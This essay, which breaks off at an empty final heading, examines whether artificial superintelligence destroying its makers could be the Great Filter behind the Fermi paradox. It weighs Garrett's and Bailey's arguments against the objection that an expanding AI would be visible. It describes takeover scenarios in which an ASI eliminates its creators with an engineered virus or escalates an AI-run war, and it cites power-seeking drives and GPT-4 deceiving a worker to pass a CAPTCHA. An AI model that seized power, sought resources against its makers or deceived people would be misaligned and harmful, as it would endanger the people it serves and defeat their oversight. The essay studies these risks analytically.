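# AI as the Great Filter: could superintelligence explain the Fermi paradox?

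## The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between how likely life seems, given billions of old stars, and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. Some writers explain it by proposing that each technological civilisation builds an artificial superintelligence that destroys the civilisation before it can spread into space. The astronomer Michael Garrett gave the idea its best-known form in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). Bailey had already presented a version of it to intelligence analysts in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023).

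An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every domain. A program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats everyone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines ASI more strictly, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

### Fermi's question and the age of the Galaxy

The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The group had been talking about flying saucers, and the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, examined letters from the three guests who were still alive in 1984. None of them recalled Fermi doubting that aliens exist. Herbert York remembered him suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last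 long enough to achieve it. The AI explanation developed from this last idea, which is as old as Fermi's question.

In 1975, Michael Hart argued that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have developed space travel and colonised the Galaxy as humans colonised the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded, they do not exist. Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980 by replacing the colonists with self-replicating machines. A probe would land, mine raw material, build copies of itself and send them on. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" did not appear in print until 1977, and Gray thinks Hart and Tipler deserve the credit for the argument.

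Their argument is strong because the Galaxy is so old. The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old and 100,000 light years across, so a ship at a tenth of the speed of light needs a million years to cross it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a ship could have made the crossing 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Stops for mining and building would not lengthen the journey enough to matter. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that self-replicating probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of light speed, and within perhaps twenty million at 1%.

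Even very slow ships could settle the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) modelled a wave of settlement by ships of limited speed and range, and included the motion of the stars. Stars near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres per second, and the fastest of them at roughly 100, so a settled star carries its inhabitants along until new stars come within reach. At 100 kilometres per second, the wave crosses the Galaxy in 300 million years, a little over 2% of the Galaxy's age. They treat this as an upper limit on the crossing time, whatever the ships can do. Settlement could also have begun around many stars much older than the Sun. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun.

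A preference for not expanding can explain why we see no other civilisations only if every civilisation shares it and none ever changes its mind, because a single expanding civilisation would be enough to undermine the explanation. Bostrom notes that a change of mind after fifty thousand years would still be early on this timescale.

Gray denies that any of this amounts to a paradox. Hart's conclusion assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth, and that their colonies would last. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues model how the last two assumptions could fail. In their model, if settlements eventually die out and good planets are scarce, large regions of an otherwise inhabited Galaxy stay empty for long periods, and the Earth could lie in one of them.

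A technosignature is any observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal, a probe or the waste heat of large structures. The Great Silence is the fact that nobody has confirmed one from another civilisation. But radio searches have covered only a tiny part of the possibilities. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat a comparison with someone who checks a small pool's worth of seawater and declares the ocean free of dolphins. These gaps in the search are good reasons to reject Hart's claim that no other civilisation exists, but weaker reasons to reject the narrower claim that none has visibly remade whole regions of space.

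### From dead matter to a visible expansion

The economist Robin Hanson built on the narrower claim. In *The Great Filter* (1998) Hanson asked what stops ordinary dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, and laid out the path as a chain:

1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
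5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

Hanson did not mean his list of steps from lifeless matter to space colonization to be complete. As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed the whole path, so at least one step must be much harder than it looks. The Great Filter is the step or steps that make completing the path so improbable. Biologists had offered plausible accounts of how each early step happened, and technological optimists had an equally plausible account of how our descendants would reach the stars, but Hanson argued that at least one of these accounts had to be wrong.

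The later argument about AI depends on step nine, an expansion that others could see. Colonists would move from star to star, take asteroids apart for solar collectors, perhaps enclose stars, and spread beyond the reach of any single disaster. They need not be the species that started the expansion. Hanson explicitly counted machine intelligences among them, including uploaded minds. A species that dies out after launching machines that go on to fill its galaxy has therefore passed the filter, while one that lives on its home planet for a billion years has not. Any proposed filter must stop the expansion itself, no matter who or what would carry it out.

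In *The Great Filter*, a review that grew out of an astronomy symposium, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) report that some participants thought the whole concept was flawed because the search for extraterrestrial intelligence has barely begun. They reply that we would readily have detected a colonisation explosion by now. This reply assumes that colonists leave visible marks. Hanson defended that assumption with an evolutionary argument that groups using more of the available matter and energy outgrow groups using less, so restraint would have to be nearly universal to keep the sky looking natural.

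### How strong the filter is

*Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) estimates that the Great Filter is at least a factor of 10²⁰. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the chance that a given star does so can hardly be much above one in 10²⁰.

The chances of passing successive steps multiply, so it makes sense to measure each step's share of the filter logarithmically, in powers of ten. If a tenth of a 10²⁰ filter lies ahead of us, eighteen of its twenty powers of ten are behind us and two are still to come. Our chance of passing is then 1%, or less, since the filter may be bigger than 10²⁰. More generally, if a fraction f of the filter lies ahead, the chance of getting through is at most about 10⁻²⁰ᶠ.

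| Share of the filter still ahead (logarithmic) | Greatest chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 1 in 10 billion |

Even a small share of the Great Filter ahead of us would be alarming, but failing to pass it does not have to mean extinction. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson describes two ways humanity's chance of colonizing space could fall below 1%. Humanity may be unlikely to survive until it can launch colonists, or it may survive and then stop every would-be colonist forever.

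The number also depends on including other galaxies. If we trust our observations only within the Milky Way, which has 100 billion or so stars, the filter is 10¹¹. If a tenth of that, on a logarithmic scale, is still ahead, the chance of getting through it is about 8%. The tenth is an assumption, because counting stars gives the size of the whole filter but not how it divides between past and future. Hanson guessed that almost all of it lies behind us, perhaps at the origin of life.

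### Early and late filters

If the main obstacle comes before humanity's present stage (an early filter), we are a rare exception and have already passed it. If it comes after (a late filter), civilisations like ours may be common, but nearly all of them fail, or at least never produce anything visible.

Bostrom looks for candidates for an early filter among steps that happened only once on Earth and took a very long time. The passage from simple cells to complex ones fits because it took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, never happened again. Some biologists dispute that it was so special, but Wilman and colleagues call it the most common suggestion. They find the origin of life less convincing as a filter because life seems to have appeared soon after Earth became habitable.

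How long a step took, however, is limited evidence of how hard it was, as an example from Hanson shows. Suppose you have one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail. When you succeed, the first two locks take about as long as usual, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each. The last two times are the same because only runs that finish within the hour count. Similarly, we can only observe a history of life in which every step needed to produce us succeeded. We may be able to use the dates of those steps to tell easy steps from hard ones, but not to tell hard steps from nearly impossible ones.

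The filter does not require any single step to be extremely improbable. Hanson supposed about nine hard biological steps, preceded by a suitable star system and followed by the avoidance of self-destruction. If each of these eleven steps has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of passing all of them is 10⁻²², so about one of the 10²² stars in the observable universe would be expected to produce a civilization that does. Most of this filter is behind humanity, but the chance of avoiding self-destruction would still be only 1%.

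A late filter has to be extraordinarily reliable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that the paradox would hardly change if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves, because out of a million, ten thousand would still be left to expand. Bostrom rules out asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes because some civilisations would escape them by luck. He also rules out collapses like Rome's, because a delay of a few thousand years is too short to matter. His best candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always ruins its discoverers. His 2008 list of risks included superintelligent AI with destructive goals, nuclear war and engineered disease.

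This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could not be very improbable, which would rule it out as a major part of the filter. To explain the silence, the remaining steps would then have to be harder, including those we have yet to take. Microbes would be bad news, fossils of many-celled creatures worse, and the skeleton of something like a vertebrate worst of all. The life must be independent because, as Hanson observed, microbes that had merely travelled from one planet to the other would leave us about as ignorant as before. Our own existence doesn't show that life arises easily, because every observer finds that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rare it is.

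Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, checked the argument with Bayesian statistics. They used three probabilities: r, that a suitable planet develops primitive life; s, that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours; and q, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The probability that none of N suitable planets produces a visible civilisation is (1 − rsq)ᴺ. For a huge N this is negligible unless rsq is tiny, so at least one of the three must be small. Discovering microbes elsewhere would make larger values of r more likely, which would make it more likely that s or q is small.

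When Verendel and Häggström started from independent, evenly spread guesses about r, s and q, finding microbes lowered expected q. The same happened when they gave much more weight to very small values, down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But when they assumed that r, s and q are always equal, as if a universe were equally friendly or hostile to complexity at every level, finding microbes raised expected q, which made alien life good news. They consider that last assumption too extreme, and it is hard to see why the chemistry of the first cell should be linked to the fate of technological societies. Still, Bostrom's conclusion requires the steps to be largely unrelated, and nobody has shown that they are.

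### The Drake equation

Astronomers had been dividing up a similar chain since 1961, when Frank Drake wrote down an equation to give a meeting at Green Bank its structure. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are detectable by radio at one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
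- ne is the average number of planets per such system on which life could exist.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life does arise.
- fi is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligent life.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology detectable across interstellar distances.
- L is the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable.

In the Drake equation, the factors before L multiply to give the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable, gives the number detectable at any one time, just as a town's births per year times the average lifespan gives its population. A late filter that destroys civilisations shortens L, and Garrett argues that AI does this.

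The Drake equation and the Great Filter concern different things, though. Drake's N counts the civilisations in one galaxy that are transmitting at one moment, and the equation treats each as a single entity with a single lifetime, L. Hanson complained that it treats a vanished civilisation as gone for good. Vidal and colleagues ask what L could mean for a civilisation with colonies, some of which die while others change beyond recognition. A small L can explain why radio telescopes detect no signals, but it explains the lack of expansion only if whatever stops the transmissions also leaves nothing behind that could spread.

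## The case that AI destroys civilisations before they spread

AI can be a late filter only if nearly every civilisation builds it and is destroyed by it while still living on a single planet. Several writers have argued that AI meets these conditions better than any other danger.

### Earlier versions

The worry that AI could destroy civilisations goes back almost to the first radio searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, quotes the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who warned in 1965 that "profound crises lie in wait for a developing civilization" and that one of them might be fatal. His example was the creation of artificial intelligent beings. Charbonneau thinks that SETI researchers tend to project the fears of their own time onto alien civilisations, such as nuclear war in the 1960s and AI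 now.

*AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, gives the main reason to favour AI over other late filters. A species might never threaten itself with nuclear weapons, but any advancing civilisation would probably start building AI, and even a peaceful one could get it wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states in one sentence that an inevitable but uncontrollable superintelligence could explain the Fermi paradox.

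Some papers link AI to the Fermi paradox without arguing that it destroys its makers. Of the two papers Garrett cites as precursors for the idea that AI is a great filter, only Bailey's is about AI killing its makers. The other, Bennett's *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2021), argues that we may be unable to recognise alien signals. A message compressed as far as possible has no patterns left, so it looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder. Bennett mentions the destruction of humans only in a parenthesis, and the aliens in this explanation are alive and communicating. In the simulations behind *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way in most runs, and we hear nothing because it would probably ignore biological life or just study it.

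### Bailey's argument by elimination

Bailey, a data scientist at the US National Intelligence University, arrived at AI as the filter by ruling out the alternatives, starting with natural disasters. Bailey cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Even at the higher rate, natural disasters would end only about 1.4% of civilisations within 200 years. That is far too few for them to be a late filter, if a civilisation needs only a few centuries to start spreading.

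The geological record probably understates how often asteroids sterilise planets, because we could never find the crater of an impact that had wiped out our ancestors. Bailey uses this as a second argument that natural disasters are less likely to be the filter. But if such impacts are more common than our record suggests, they should destroy more life on other planets, which makes natural disasters a better candidate.

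Bailey thinks that a filter must strike too fast for an intelligent species to respond, and that among the dangers people create, climate change is serious but comes with plenty of warning. Nuclear war is fast enough, but humanity has survived two world wars and the Cold War, nuclear powers fear retaliation, and the weapons take rare expertise to build. That leaves technologies that spread easily and that people neither fully understand nor control, with AI as the obvious example.

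Nuclear war is harder to dismiss than this suggests. Our survival of the Cold War has the same problem as the missing crater, because nobody would be left to draw conclusions if a nuclear war had killed everyone. An argument by elimination also requires a complete list of possible causes, and Bailey leaves out engineered disease, which Bostrom included.

Bailey also has a direct argument that AI is dangerous. An advanced AI would be a second intelligent species on the planet, and the last time that happened, modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them. There may be room for only one most intelligent species. Someone might reply that the urge to conquer is a leftover of evolution, which a machine need not share. Bailey answers with two theses from Bostrom:

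- **Orthogonality:** any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not come to want what we want.
- **Instrumental convergence:** agents with very different final goals will find many of the same sub-goals useful, such as staying in existence, gaining resources and power, and improving themselves.

People and machines would then compete for the same resources, and a machine able to improve itself might quickly surpass its makers. As an early sign, Bailey points to a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. But the model deceived the worker to finish a task that testers had set, which is different from pursuing its own goals. The theses give more reason to expect conflict between AI and its makers than to expect silence, since, as Bailey recognises,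 an AI seeking resources would also look for them in space.

Bailey recommends that the United States lead a global moratorium on some forms of AI research and that its intelligence agencies work with allies to analyse the risks.

### The Copernican principle and the doomsday calculation

Bailey's case for a late filter depends on rejecting early ones. Bailey rejects them using the Copernican principle, which says we should treat the Earth as a typical planet of its kind. If life almost never starts, the Earth is an extraordinary exception, and Bailey thinks this counts against the idea that life is so rare.

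But Earth is not a random sample of rocky planets, because observers always find themselves on a planet where life arose, however rare such planets are. Bailey recognises this effect in the case of asteroids but does not apply it to the origin of life. Bailey's supporting evidence includes the many rocky planets found by space telescopes and the microbes that live in boiling and acidic places on Earth, but neither shows how often chemistry turns into life. Bailey also cites work suggesting that thermodynamics favours living systems, which is more relevant but does not give a rate.

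Bailey's other reason for expecting a late filter is the doomsday argument, associated with the philosopher John Leslie. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human ever born. Either a catastrophe limits humanity to 100 billion people in total, or humanity spreads into space and the total reaches 10¹⁸. Before considering your place in the order, you consider the two outcomes equally likely. Your chance of being among the first 60 billion is 0.6 if the total is 100 billion, but tiny if it is 10¹⁸, so learning your place should make you think catastrophe is much more likely.

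Bailey puts the probability of expansion at about 0.001, but gets this number by dividing 60 billion by 10¹⁴ instead of 10¹⁸. With the stated figure, the calculation is:

(6 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.5) / (6 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 10⁻⁷

On Bailey's assumptions, the chance of expansion is one in ten million, ten thousand times lower than the paper reports. But the correction doesn't strengthen the case against AI. The 60 billion cancels out, so a Roman farmer comparing the same two totals would have got the same answer. The calculation doesn't involve AI or aliens, and it can't be used to identify the catastrophe. Bailey also acknowledges that philosophers dispute who should count as an observer in this kind of reasoning.

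### Garrett's premises

Garrett doesn't need the doomsday argument. His case starts from the development of technology on Earth and extends it to everyone else:

1. Technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way, and each develops AI and then ASI early in its technical history.
2. AI advances much faster than the ability to live on other planets.
3. While a civilisation is confined to one planet, AI causes a catastrophe that ends it.
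4. Nearly every civilisation misjudges the danger until it is too late.

The second premise rests on a difference between improving AI and settling space. Improving AI mostly takes computation and data, and AI can increasingly help with it. Settling space means dealing with energy limits, materials, a hostile environment and the weaknesses of the body. Garrett thought ASI might be a few decades away, and a self-sustaining settlement many decades or even centuries away. The gap looks even wider in late 2026, because AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI and no one has settled another planet.

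Garrett describes two kinds of catastrophe. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, and its speed escalates a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. This could lead to a nuclear war that destroys both the AI and its makers, leaving nothing to send signals. In the other, an ASI no longer needs its makers and sees their use of energy and space as a nuisance, so it eliminates them, perhaps with an engineered virus. He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because an ASI would gain little from joining with a body that needs constant upkeep and wears out.

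The great strength of this argument is that it assumes only that AI is useful, that rivals compete, and that AI is difficult to control, so it could apply even to aliens whose psychology differs from ours. A nation that slows AI development to make it safer could fall behind one that doesn't, so a society may continue even if many of its people are worried.

Still, the argument has to hold for every kind of society. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked what would destroy an industrial planet whose single ruler lived for a thousand years and banned the research. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) questions the fourth premise, on the grounds that Garrett's judgement that all civilisations will probably miscalculate relies so heavily on our own outlook. Humanity is our only example of a civilisation approaching ASI, and we don't yet know the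 outcome.

### From 200 years to one or two civilisations

Garrett turns the argument into a number with the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 suitable planets per year. For the three factors that cover life, intelligence and technology he takes another 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. Then

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

If AI limits L to between 100 and 200 years, the Galaxy contains one or two communicating civilisations at a time, compared with 10,000 if civilisations lasted a million years. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett gave a lifetime of less than 100 years, counting from about 1960, when humans could first signal between the stars, to an estimated arrival of ASI around 2040.

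He thinks present radio surveys would miss civilisations this rare for two reasons. Ordinary leakage, such as the combined signals of mobile phone masts, is very hard to detect even from the nearest stars. Military radar and other powerful beams would carry much further, but the large telescopes that could detect them cover only a tiny patch of sky at once. If only one or two civilisations in the Galaxy were transmitting, a telescope would almost certainly be pointing somewhere else. A serious search would need to monitor nearly the whole sky.

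The null results are therefore compatible with a short L, but they are weak evidence for one, because a search that would miss two civilisations could easily miss two hundred.

Garrett has since obtained the same number from a story in which nobody has to die. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with the time during which our instruments could detect a civilisation. He assumes that its technology grows exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a lower level, K_min, and an upper level, K_max. The detectable period then lasts

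τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α

With a millionfold range between the two levels and technology that doubles every five years, τ is about 100 years. That again gives one detectable civilisation in the Galaxy, though others may have moved on to technologies we can't see. In *SETI's blind spot*, Garrett (2026) repeats the model and suggests that the silence may come from short detectable phases rather than from a shortage of advanced civilisations. So we can't tell from the figure of one or two whether AI kills civilisations or just makes them hard to see.

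The 2024 equation also gives a small N only if AI stops practically every civilisation. A rate of 0.01 means one new civilisation every century, or 50 million over the past five billion years. Because L is an average, a few long-lived survivors can raise it greatly. If 99 civilisations in 100 die after 200 years and the other one lasts ten million years, the average is about 100,000 years and N is about 1,000.

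### How much depends on biology

The optimistic 0.1 for life, intelligence and technology does most of the work. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. Keeping his astronomical factor at 0.1 and changing the other two quantities gives the following values of N:

| Life, intelligence and technology combined | L = 200 years | L = 1 million years | L = 100 million years |
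|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.002 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 0.1 |

At 10⁻⁸, the Galaxy would usually be empty even if civilisations lasted 100 million years on average. Explaining the silence would then require no AI filter or any other late filter.

Nobody knows which row is right. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that the apparent paradox comes from ignoring this uncertainty and entering a single best guess for each factor. In the paper's invented example, nine factors each have a best guess of 0.1, so the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 10⁻⁴³. If we instead know only that each factor lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and draw the nine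 values at random many times, the galaxy is empty in 21% of cases, because several factors are sometimes small together.

They then did this for the real equation in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random. The median result was an optimistic 100 civilisations in the Galaxy, but in 30% of cases N was below one, which they treat as our being alone.

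In the second version they used their own ranges. The origin of life was by far the largest source of uncertainty, since nobody knows how life began, how much suitable material a young planet offers, or how improbable the chemical steps are. They set the median rate at one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The probability that we are alone was 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

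Taking the silence itself into account raised the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy to somewhere between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure comes from finding nothing at 1,000 nearby stars, and the high one from assuming that a civilisation elsewhere in the Galaxy would have settled our region by now. The median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of at least 7, and in one case by 10³⁷, while the median for L fell by a factor of about two at most. The fraction of planets with life changed more because it was uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, compared with eight for L.

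A defender of Garrett has some good replies. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord spread their guesses for L evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 100 years to ten billion. That gives a lifetime of 100 to 200 years a probability of only about 4%, and the argument about AI is a reason to raise it. They also dismiss late filters as speculation about the motives of all aliens, but that complaint applies better to a universal preference for hiding than to a technology that is hard for anyone to control. Finally, they say their conclusion about L could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the factors behind us to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding a second, independent origin of life in the solar system would greatly reduce that uncertainty.

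An AI filter is still possible given these replies, but our failure to detect other civilisations is still not a reason to believe in one. If the Galaxy may well be empty because life is rare, the case that AI destroys civilisations has to rest on what we know about AI.

### Regulation and other planets

Garrett proposes two remedies, strict global regulation of AI and a faster effort to settle other planets. He concludes that regulation will be very difficult, "if not impossible", because governments have different priorities and will be tempted to bend the rules for military advantage, research is spread across the world, and the technology changes faster than the law.

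Anyone who believes that AI is the Great Filter should expect ordinary regulation to fail. Regulation is an obvious idea, so many of the 50 million civilisations in Garrett's equation would presumably have tried it. If it had saved even one in a thousand of the 50 million, there would be 50,000 survivors. The case for regulating AI is stronger when it doesn't rely on the Great Filter hypothesis, because a danger can be well worth reducing on Earth even if it doesn't destroy nearly every civilisation in the Galaxy.

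The second remedy is meant to prevent a single disaster from killing everyone by spreading people across several planets. If an AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure, and Garrett suggests using remote outposts to test advanced AI in isolation. The first difficulty is that, under his own second premise, ASI arrives long before the settlements do. He expects AI to be a key tool for reaching other planets, but using it to speed up settlement also means building the dangerous technology sooner. A moratorium like the one Bailey wants would at least help with the timing by slowing AI down.

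Even a settlement built in time would protect against only one of the two catastrophes. If AI-driven war destroyed everything on the home planet, including the AI, a colony that could feed and repair itself would survive. But distance would not protect the colony from an ASI that outlived its makers and had the means and a reason to travel. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so software could cross that quickly over any open link, and a test outpost would need some way to send its results home. Machines also need no air or food on the journey and tolerate acceleration that would kill a person. A reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that superintelligent AIs would be at the colony before the humans arrived.

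## The objection that an expanding AI would be visible

An ASI that could follow human colonists to Mars could probably travel to other stars too. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that AI is the Great Filter. The filter has to explain why nothing has visibly spread through space, and an AI that destroyed its makers might do the spreading itself. The objection has five steps:

1. The Great Filter must prevent visible expansion, whether the makers or their machines would carry it out.
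2. An ASI capable of replacing its makers would also be capable of expanding beyond its home star system.
3. Most goals would give an ASI a reason to gather matter and energy there.
4. We see no such expansion.
5. Therefore ASI takeover cannot be the main part of the Great Filter.

The first premise is part of the filter's definition. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, says the filter prevents civilisations that are "big and visible on astronomical scales".

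Garrett and Bailey can't easily reject the next two premises, because their own arguments supply them. Garrett writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially suited to exploring space. Bailey expects AIs to look for resources in space, and instrumental convergence gives AIs the same reason to leave their home planet as to turn on their makers. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an ASI that wanted energy badly enough to kill for it would have little reason to stop at one planet. In his original essay, Hanson expected expanding life to fill almost every niche with usable matter or energy, including backwaters like our solar system. Once that expansion was well under way, only a similarly advanced one should be able to stop it.

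The objection doesn't apply to Garrett's other catastrophe, in which AI-controlled weapons start a war that destroys the AI along with the civilization that built it. But then AI is just one more way to start a nuclear war, and the war would have to be so destructive that no survivors ever rebuilt.

### Disasters that leave nothing behind

An engineered disease avoids the problem, because a virus that kills its makers can't build starships. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled this kind of filter. Suppose that E people or groups in a civilisation could each end it, and that each does so with probability P in any year. The chance that the civilisation is still communicating after y years is

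C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

and half of all such civilisations fall silent within about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

To estimate E for the Earth, Sotos counted the people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each had a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilisation, half of all civilisations like ours would be gone in about 390 years. After 80 such halvings, or about 31,000 years, one in 10²⁴ would be left. That is strong enough for a Great Filter, and fast enough to work before most civilisations could settle other stars.

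The survival rate gets so low because Sotos gives every civilisation the same constant E and P. If one civilisation in a million developed a reliable defence, about one in a million would survive indefinitely. Disease therefore has to be almost impossible to defend against, but each civilisation it kills stays silent. Sotos suggests that epidemic malware could end a civilisation of machines in a similar way. This could save the AI explanation only if the malware destroyed nearly every ASI before the ASI had spread to many star systems.

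We can also use astronomy to rule out some disasters unrelated to AI. If civilisations often ended by running a physics experiment that made space itself collapse, and the collapse spread at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, we would see its effects on the stars around them.

### How the objection developed

Critics made this objection well before Garrett's paper. *Great Filter*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits it to the researcher Katja Grace, who published "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters" on 5 November 2010. It also refers readers to Hanson's *Beware future filters*, published the day before. According to the entry, people often overlook the objection, and even Bostrom listed superintelligent AI as a candidate filter.

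In another post, Hanson urged readers to take seriously the chance of a disaster that would stop humanity from using the resources of space, and added in parentheses that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An unfriendly AI (UFAI) is one whose goals are incompatible with human flourishing.

The remark inspired *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which appeared on LessWrong no later than December 2012. Gregory Lewis republished it under his own name in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis added that two common beliefs are in tension. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think that unfriendly AI is the main danger, since the many civilisations that failed before us did not produce expanding AIs. Anyone confident that unfriendly AI is the main danger should therefore think that most of the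 filter is behind us.

Some of Lewis's readers thought the argument was not new. One said that people around the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, had always believed that unfriendly AI made the silence harder to explain. Another asked whether anyone could name a writer who had ever seriously claimed the opposite. That view, the commenter wrote, requires every robotic civilisation, rather than every biological one, to decide against colonising the galaxy. A reader who had seen so many refutations of the view that they assumed it was popular looked for a supporter and couldn't find one. Someone else then pointed to the writer George Dvorsky and to Wikipedia's list of possible explanations.

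In *The Great Filter is early or AI is hard* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before a civilisation builds one. If AI is easy to build, humanity might already have built it or be about to, so the filter must come before humanity's present stage. Progress since 2014 has made it much less plausible that AI is hard to build, which leaves the early filter.

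Armstrong's readers objected that the filter could come just before AI, which would leave humanity perhaps 50 years. But someone replied that civilisations would probably develop technologies in different orders, so it would be odd if they all discovered the deadly one right before ASI.

Another reader questioned the word "easily". If there is a Great Filter, something surprising must be true somewhere, and we may have misunderstood astrophysics. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that anything self-replicating, biological or not, could survive the trip between stars. That would defeat the second premise, but it wouldn't help Garrett's argument, because the distances would then explain the lack of expansion whether or not AI kills anyone.

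A Great Filter must stop nearly every civilisation. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argued in *Don’t fear the Filter* that global warming and nuclear war are poor candidates because too many civilisations would escape them. He allowed that unfriendly AI might work as a filter in theory, but found it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would fall to it. Together with the visibility objection, this means that AI can be the filter only if almost every civilisation loses control of its AI and almost every AI that takes over then fails to expand visibly.

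### Counting the expanding AIs

On Garrett's own numbers, the AI explanation allows very few exceptions. In his equation, 0.01 new communicating civilisations appear in the Galaxy each year, which makes about 10⁸ over 10¹⁰ years. If only one in a million of them left an expanding AI, the Galaxy would have produced about 100 such AIs.

This assumes that civilisations have always arisen at the same rate, which is a simplification. The earliest stars had little of the material that makes rocky planets, and it took more than four billion years for a species on Earth to invent radio. But the 50 million civilisations from the last five billion years alone would have left 50 expanding AIs, and most of them would have had plenty of time to reach us.

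If the expected number of expanding AIs is n, and each civilisation's fate is independent of the others, the chance that there are none is about e⁻ⁿ. For 10⁸ civilisations, this gives:

| Share of civilisations that leave an expanding AI | Expected number in the Galaxy | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 37% |
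| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% |

The limit is stricter still if we include other galaxies. The 10²⁰ stars in Hanson's estimate are equivalent to about a billion Milky Ways. If civilisations arose in all of them at Garrett's rate, there would have been up to 10¹⁷ civilisations. We could have noticed the expansion of only some of these, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago.

A defender of the AI explanation could assume that civilisations arise far less often. If only a hundred had ever arisen in the Galaxy, it wouldn't be surprising if none had left an expanding AI. But their rarity, rather than AI, would then be the main explanation for the silence.

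Challenging the assumption of independence is more promising. If all ASIs had the same reason not to expand, or if they all expanded in a way we couldn't see, a hundred million civilisations would be no more likely to produce an exception than one. They might all have limited goals, for example, or expand at almost the speed of light. But any such explanation has to hold for machines that many different species built for many different purposes.

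### From the empty sky to the risk on Earth

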